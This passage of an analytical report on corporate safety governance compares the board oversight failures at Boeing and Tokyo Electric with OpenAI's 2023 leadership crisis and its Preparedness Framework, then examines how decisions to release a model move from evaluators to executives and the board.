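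Morgan Zurn, the judge in the case, largely refused to dismiss it in September 2021. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board set up no reporting system for "mission critical" aircraft safety and that it failed to respond properly to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. She assumed the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and no trial followed.

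The parties settled in November 2021. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing promised changes to its board, which Zurn (2026) listed in a later ruling in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. At least three directors must have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and different people must serve as chief executive and chair. A new safety organisation reports to both the chief engineer and the board's Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing had set up that committee in 2019, and the settlement included it in the agreed terms.

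### The safety committee and the door plug

The 2026 ruling arose from another serious failure at Boeing. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the plug for a repair, and nobody had put them back.

By then the directors were receiving a great deal of information. Zurn counted at least 23 meetings of the Aerospace Safety Committee between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety every time it met. The committee received registers of safety risks, updates on employees' complaints and reports on incidents, which managers aimed to deliver within 24 hours. It met within a day of the blowout, a much better response than the optional call of 2018, and some members planned to join a factory inspection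 that took place later that month.

But manufacturing was still unreliable. An FAA audit after the blowout found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The National Transportation Safety Board described "systemic nonconformance issues". In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA on Congress's orders reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture.

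The committee could not have known about the missing bolts. The workers who opened the door plug did not record removing them, so inspectors had no reason to check and no one had anything to report upwards. But directors did know about a related weakness. Boeing relies on employees to stamp each manufacturing step as complete, and reports to the board's audit committee showed that incorrect stamping had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023. According to the 2023 report, management's remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement.

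Shareholders argued that dozens of such reports were red flags that the board had ignored. Zurn disagreed and dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026. She found at most "yellow flags", most of which came with an explanation of how managers were responding. Many were unrelated to the door plug. If any report of a problem could make directors liable, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer reports. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), partners at the law firm that defended Boeing's directors, note that the dismissal was with prejudice, so these shareholders cannot bring the same claims again.

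The ruling is a reasonable test of whether directors acted in bad faith, which is what *Caremark* requires, but a weak test of whether they controlled the risk. As at Silicon Valley Bank, a committee heard for years that a control was not improving, and it is unclear whether any director asked what would happen if the next report showed no improvement either.

Zurn also distinguished legal risk, where directors have no discretion to let the company break the law, from business risk, where courts defer to them. She treated Boeing's monthly production targets as business decisions, although the shareholders said the targets put pressure on safety. A voluntary threshold at an AI developer would probably also count as a business decision unless a law required the company to follow it. Directors who knowingly let management loosen such a threshold might therefore face little risk of liability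 under *Caremark*, even if outsiders thought the decision dangerous.

### The accountable executive

The FAA's rules on safety management systems, in Part 5 of its regulations, also require each company to name an accountable executive. This person must have final authority over the operations that the rules cover, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. The executive signs the company's safety policy, regularly reviews its safety performance and orders corrections when that performance is poor. The FAA issued the rules in 2015 and gave airlines until March 2018 to comply. In 2024 it extended them to companies that both design and build aircraft, including Boeing.

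Under these rules, a company looks for hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the company adds controls and assesses the risk again. It must also state which levels of management may accept a risk. For instance, a head of maintenance might be allowed to accept a small risk, while a larger one goes to the accountable executive. The rules do not require the board to approve either decision.

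Naming one accountable executive prevents anyone from later claiming that the decision belonged to someone else. The executive also controls the budget and so cannot blame a lack of money. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, committees received reports of breaches for years, and no single manager had to either end them or accept the risk in their own name. An AI developer could easily adopt the idea by requiring one executive to sign a statement before each release explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

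The accountable executive usually also answers for deliveries and revenue, so the arrangement does not address the conflict of interest. The safety managers whom the rules require report to that same executive, whereas a bank's chief risk officer needs the board's approval and has access to its risk committee. Requiring a signature makes it clear whom to blame, which may make an executive more careful, but it does not make the signed estimate more accurate. The board would still have to decide who holds the post, what risks that person may accept alone, and when to overrule or dismiss them.

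### Tokyo Electric's 15.7-metre estimate

Guidelines that the Japanese government revised in 2006 required nuclear plants to withstand even a very rare tsunami if it could reasonably be expected, and operators had to reassess their plants against this standard. Each operator worked out the wave height to build for at its own site, and the regulator reviewed that figure rather than setting one itself.

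The main reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood about 10 metres above sea level, and Tokyo Electric had assumed a maximum tsunami of less than 6 metres. A 2002 assessment by a government research body made this look too low. The body concluded that a very large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima, where historians knew of no earlier one. In 2008 Tokyo Electric's engineers modelled such an earthquake and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the site. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives 15.6 metres and attributes the figure to the government's assessment, but the company calculated the wave height from the earthquake that the assessment described.

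In June 2008, staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, and discussed what a sea wall would involve. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the 2002 assessment was a sound basis for design. Tokyo Electric would keep its existing assumptions in the meantime. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, learned of the estimate soon afterwards. In February 2009, a nuclear manager mentioned the possibility of a tsunami of about 14 metres at a meeting with the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu.

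The estimate therefore reached several board members, but it does not appear to have come before the board for a decision. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, describes the four men as inside directors, meaning they were both managers and board members. If only inside directors know about a problem, the board can hardly act as a check on management.

Asking for a second opinion was defensible. The more serious fault was that Tokyo Electric took no precautions while it waited, such as watertight doors or a backup power supply on higher ground, and set no date by which it would act if the experts still disagreed. It did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator until March 7, 2011. Four days later, with the study still unfinished, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

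### Whether the executives could have foreseen it

Shareholders sued in March 2012, according to *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* by Kaido (2022), one of their lawyers. As in the Boeing cases, they sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Tokyo Electric. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen (then about $97 billion), of which no individual could pay more than a tiny fraction. The presiding judge, Yoshihide Asakura, found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022).

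The Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling on June 6, 2025. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have heeded the research and taken steps such as moving emergency power uphill. The executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible, Taipei Times (2025) reported. The High Court held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, reported that the court did not consider such long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures.

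The executives had also won in the criminal courts. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro, according to *News Watch*, from the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Katsumata had died in 2024. The shareholders said they would take the civil case to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a 2026 survey by Nippon.com, gives the High Court's decision as the latest in that suit, and no later ruling was known by early October 2026. The company itself had to compensate evacuees, but the courts rejected claims that the government was liable.

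The courts' argument on foreseeability is a serious one. We now know that the wave came, but in 2008 the 15.7-metre estimate was one result from one model. It rested on an assessment that some specialists doubted and that the government's disaster-planning council had not adopted for the coast off Fukushima. Large companies receive many alarming estimates, most of which turn out to be wrong. In the criminal case, the judges also asked whether the danger had been clear enough to oblige the executives to shut the reactors down until they had built defences, which would have been very costly. If directors were personally liable whenever they failed to act on a disputed warning, they might close useful plants or discourage staff from producing such estimates.

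However, an executive could think the warning was probably wrong and still be running an unacceptable risk by rejecting it. The 2002 assessment put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. If an executive thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the assessment was right about Fukushima, and every such earthquake led to core damage, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage. An executive who put the chance at one in a hundred would get 1 in 50,000, well within the benchmark. The American figure did not bind Tokyo Electric, and the calculation is crude, but it shows that the decision depended on how much a manager trusted one report.

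A board can sensibly spend money on a precaution on much weaker evidence than the High Court would have needed to find that four people owed their company damages. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to when directors should act, although it does show that they may face little personal liability if they don't. This matters particularly for AI developers, because the first catastrophe of its kind will almost by definition have no precedent, and executives could truthfully say that experts had disagreed about it.

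### Control over the estimate

At both companies the outside limit was strict, and managers never asked anyone to relax it. Boeing's engineers classified the failure, and that classification determined the requirements. At Tokyo Electric, an executive decided that the higher estimate would not count until outside experts had reviewed it. Neither looked like a decision to accept more risk, so neither had to go to the board as one. Even a capability threshold written into law would have the same weakness, since a manager could put a model outside the law's scope by judging its help to a novice "limited" rather than "substantial".

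Regulators can take back part of this control. In December 2020 the US Congress barred the FAA from letting a manufacturer approve certain critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The rule addresses the assumption that went wrong in MCAS, but it requires a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the company's engineers, and that expertise would be harder to find for frontier AI models.

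An outside review still depends on the information the company provides. The Toyama District Court rejected a request by shareholders of Hokuriku Electric to stop the company from restarting two reactors. It held that directors would not normally breach their duty by restarting a plant after experts had examined its safety (Japan Today, *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*). That reasoning is sensible if the experts have accurate data. But in September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026).

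Boards can do some of this without waiting for a regulator. Boeing's directors could have required engineers to reassess how they had classified a system's failures whenever the system became more powerful, as MCAS did in 2016, and to report any test result that contradicted the assumptions behind the classification. Tokyo Electric's directors could have required managers to bring any estimate above the plant's design limit to the full board within a fixed time, even if the managers distrusted it, with a plan for interim precautions and a date for a final decision. An AI developer's board could similarly require managers to send it the evaluators' original judgment of a dangerous capability alongside management's final one, and to explain any difference before the release.

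## OpenAI in November 2023: directors, investors and staff

OpenAI's directors used the strongest power a board has when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Directors at Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, by contrast, used their powers late or not at all. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Much of the evidence, including sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026, comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company, Altman and Microsoft.

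### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners and its directors owed their loyalty to its mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all subjects, benefits humanity. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for computing power. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. The nonprofit's board remained "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", according to the dismissal notice (OpenAI, 2023).

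Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, she thought this depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed $13 billion in three rounds but had no board seat and no vote. Piedmont Exedra also reported testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about its contracts with OpenAI. Microsoft built OpenAI's supercomputers, held a licence to sell products based on its technology, could place 20 employees at OpenAI, and could take part in "major decisions" that affected commercial use of the technology. Microsoft also had a great deal at stake under the profit cap. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return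 of $92 billion, about seven times the investment.

### The case against Altman

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to his sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had thought it impossible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. Six directors remained: Altman, Sutskever, the company's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner.

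Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

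The directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" for the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. The statement gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Three more people then resigned, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

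The directors then had to defend their decision. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. She testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" but that she had wanted him to stay, because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Nadella also asked what had happened. He told the court that he never got a meaningful answer, and called the board's handling "amateur city".

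Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, at least in those circumstances.

That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied this and said she had not arranged the call.

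Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and said it would match their pay.

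On Monday, November 20, employees told the board in an open letter that they might resign and join Microsoft unless every director stepped down and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. By most counts at the time, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number above 750. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

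The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares to outside investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended the sale and made the shares nearly worthless. It is unclear how many people signed for this reason, since many also admired Altman or wanted to keep their team together. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth.

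Late on Tuesday, November 21, the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce whom the employees' letter had suggested, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

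| Period | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the reinstatement | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| From March 2024 | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

### What the directors could not control

The directors had the same legal powers on Tuesday as on Friday, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, computing power and technology. The researchers could leave, and Microsoft supplied the computing power and already had a licence to the technology. Nadella had said that it would not matter to Microsoft if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because Microsoft had the data, the intellectual property rights and "all the capability". Musk's lawyers asked him about this remark at the trial, according to Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of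 jealousy*.

The threat to leave was therefore much more serious than it would be at most companies. The staff could have continued similar work at an ordinary for-profit company over which the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded that reinstating Altman was the lesser evil. Sutskever gave a similar explanation, saying he had backed Altman's return as a "Hail Mary" to save the company.

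The directors may have given in too early. Signing a letter is easier than changing employer, and only a handful of people had resigned. Microsoft would have needed time to absorb hundreds of researchers, and Nadella had reasons to want OpenAI intact. He testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency" on it and that he feared a mass departure would hurt both companies. But the directors had no good way to find out how many signatories were bluffing. Waiting would have been risky, and they had neither another large source of computing power nor a chief executive whom the staff would follow.

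Nadella denied that Microsoft had pressed the board to restore Altman, though he acknowledged wanting stability, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. His denial could well be true, but it makes little difference. Microsoft's offer of jobs to all OpenAI employees left them with little to lose by leaving, and they pressured the board themselves.

### Microsoft and the new board

Microsoft also had some say in who joined the board. In messages shown at the trial, Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible directors. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had been on Amazon's board, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined in March 2024. Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored him. Legally, it could have, but the events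 of November 2023 had just shown the risks of doing so.

When OpenAI formally announced the new board on November 29, 2023, it also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Microsoft had learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only at the last moment, and an observer would make another surprise less likely. A board can't easily have a private discussion about replacing a chief executive while its largest investor's representative is in the room, although directors can usually exclude an observer from sensitive discussions.

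Microsoft gave up its board observer seat in July 2024, after less than eight months. It told OpenAI that the role was no longer necessary because the new board had made enough progress. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, which may have been the more important reason. OpenAI then said it would have no board observers. Microsoft lost some access to information but little influence, because its influence came from contracts and computing power. After OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Microsoft held a larger stake in the for-profit company than the nonprofit did.

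### The outside review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the public statement of November 17 accurately described the directors' reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss a chief executive, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor also said the old board had acted in good faith.

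The lawyers criticised the process because the directors had moved quickly, without warning any of the key people affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

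A slower process might have given the directors first-hand witnesses and examples they could share. They would then have had a better answer for Murati and Nadella, and some employees might have sided with the board. But warning Altman would also have given him time to organise, as Sutskever feared, and a more careful inquiry would not have changed who supplied the computers or what the employees' shares were worth. The board could have prepared for those pressures only by lining up a credible successor and some assurance of computing power before the vote.

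The review has limits as evidence. The directors who commissioned it had joined the board as part of the deal that returned Altman, and they used it to endorse his leadership. The published summary also contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board, only that his conduct did not require dismissal, which is a judgment about its seriousness. Still, the findings were not entirely convenient for the company, since they confirmed that the old board's stated reasons were sincere and that it had the right to act.

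### What the directors had not been told

The former directors' complaints that they were not kept informed do concern safety, even if no dangerous product prompted the dismissal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling the board. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner testified she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's.

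In a May 2024 podcast, Toner alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore could not tell how well those processes worked.

One of those processes was the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever had included the episode in his memo. Under questioning, he admitted that his only source was Murati and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

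In another incident, Microsoft reportedly released a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* calls this one of the "red flags" that led to the dismissal. If the report is right, a company's internal review can fail because a partner with its own access to the model doesn't wait for approval.

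Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims in *The Economist* in May 2024. They cited WilmerHale's conclusion that safety concerns had not caused Altman's dismissal, and argued that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer on whether ChatGPT was dangerous, but a weaker one on whether directors should have known about it, since a chat interface put the model in front of millions of new users. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman denied misleading anyone at OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle who was telling the truth.

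David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model proved safe. OpenAI disputed the facts he assumed, but the principle is sound, because directors can't oversee the people who apply the company's safety rules if they can't rely on being told whether a review happened. OpenAI's board could have reduced the problem by asking the Deployment Safety Board to send it a dated record of every review directly, rather than through Altman. The records would also have quickly shown whether the memo was right about GPT-4 Turbo.

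### A dispute about trust, not a threshold

No director claimed in November 2023 that a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, and the board was not trying to stop a release. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework only the following month. The episode is strong evidence that investors and employees can defeat a board through money, computing power and the threat to leave, but it is only indirect evidence about what would happen if directors blocked a model.

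Blocking one release might be easier than removing the chief executive. It would threaten much less of the employees' wealth, and some researchers would probably support a decision based on test results they had seen themselves. A long delay would be harder to sustain, because it would reduce revenue and the value of everyone's shares while competitors released their own models. The chief executive could then resign in protest and take much of the staff along, and the directors would face the same choice as in 2023. They would be in a stronger position if the company had published the threshold, and its employees and investors had accepted it, before anyone knew which model it would stop.

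## OpenAI since 2023: a board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI published its first thresholds on December 18, 2023, less than a month after Altman returned as chief executive. Its board has since gained formal powers over releases. Under terms OpenAI agreed to with two state attorneys general in October 2025, a board committee can halt a release. Executives still make almost every decision first, and OpenAI has disclosed little about what the committee does.

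### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI labelled the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework a "beta". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, records that the framework limited which models OpenAI could develop or release, and created a testing team and a Safety Advisory Group. The testers scored each model low, medium, high or critical on four risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. It could keep developing a model that scored high, but not one that scored critical.

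In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked the separate limits for release and for further training. He also warned that no team of testers can find everything people online will get a model to do after release, so thresholds need a safety margin.

The company's leaders would decide whether to release a model, and the board had the "right to reverse decisions", according to Thorbecke's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) overstated this power by describing it as a veto over Altman. A veto normally blocks a decision before it takes effect, whereas directors can reverse a release only once they know about it. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a board in that position could reverse the decision only after the public already had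 the model.

In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the committee oversaw major releases and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved. This power was stronger than reversal because the committee could use it before a model was released.

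### How a finding moves from evaluators to the board

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each risk category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

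Suppose that OpenAI has trained a new model that might reach High in biology. The finding would travel as follows:

1. Evaluators run automated tests, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might get around refusals. They have fixed in advance the score that suggests the model has crossed the threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
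2. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. A high test score doesn't settle the matter, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.
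4. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process, can review decisions and can demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

Every model the framework covers must go through testing, review by the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by leadership. Under the framework, the committee's review is optional, and a release doesn't have to wait for it. No rule requires the chief executive to tell the committee after rejecting the group's advice. The framework does require OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. These summaries could matter more than they seem to, since employees decided the outcome in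 November 2023 while knowing very little about the board's reasons.

The Safety Advisory Group is also less independent than a bank's risk officer. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. Members can still give honest advice, but they depend on the leadership they advise for reappointment. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster" (the framework's term).

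This arrangement is defensible because somebody has to be able to act quickly in an emergency, and a single decision-maker can't later blame a committee. But OpenAI's chief executive, like most accountable executives under the FAA's rules, is also responsible for revenue.

The chief executive's most important power is probably setting the risk tolerance. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't specify an acceptable probability, so the chief executive in effect chooses one when deciding, on the group's recommendation, which safeguards are sufficient. If the committee reviews that decision, it has no stated figure to compare it with.

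The same people control changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, and leadership decides. The 2025 version dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects, which have no thresholds. OpenAI explained both changes in the framework but did not say who had approved them.

### The clause on rivals' models

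The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards achieve less once attackers can get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened, then find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

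The clause uses "we" throughout and does not specify who may invoke it. Under the framework's general rules, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee would decide. The committee could review the decision and the board could reverse it, but neither would have to approve it first.

If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could, under this clause, let its own fall to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would estimate that risk itself. If several developers had similar clauses, they could all gradually lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

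The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's reckless release could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient, without any formal adjustment or the public acknowledgement that goes with one.

The clause has a sensible purpose, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But the argument for letting executives act quickly is weak here, because public safety rarely depends on loosening a safeguard quickly. OpenAI could require the committee's approval with little downside.

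### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit above it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, allowed the change on conditions set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a "statement of no objection" from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, counts 20 concessions by OpenAI and tracks whether the company is keeping them.

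The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Under the terms, it oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. The company is also supposed to give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

A further term requires the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance the two, and it addresses the conflict of interest that even independent directors normally have.

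According to figures OpenAI announced at the time, the Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later fundraising has probably changed these percentages, but they do not determine who appoints the board. The Foundation holds special shares called Class N stock, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

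However, the Foundation's ordinary shares give it a reason to want releases to go ahead. Not For Private Gain put their value at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A long delay to a major model could cost the Foundation billions of dollars that it plans to give away, and directors might persuade themselves that this money serves the mission. The terms stop the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits, but the Foundation's directors will still know how much its large shareholding is worth.

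The two boards also overlap almost completely. When the terms took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter may observe the company's board meetings, and the terms required OpenAI to have at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

The advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on the company's board know more about its plans than outsiders would, and a lack of information badly weakened the board of 2023. The disadvantage is that the nonprofit's directors may have to overrule a plan they have already supported at the company. Kolter doesn't have this problem, but he is only one member of his committee.

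The attorneys general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with their offices. The attorneys general are probably the only outsiders with both the power and the motive to enforce these terms. Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting their duties, but few are likely to object to a premature release that made the company money.

### A second framework for regulators

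On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy assigns the four decisions less clearly than the older one.

| Decision | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
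|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff draft threat models and thresholds, and the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | The advisory group, executives, and heads of safety, security, compliance and legal may propose updates |
| Approving | The chief executive or a designee, after the group's recommendation | The legal department runs the process, with no final approver named |
| Applying to a model | The group assesses the model, and the chief executive or a designee decides | Refers to the Preparedness Framework for details |
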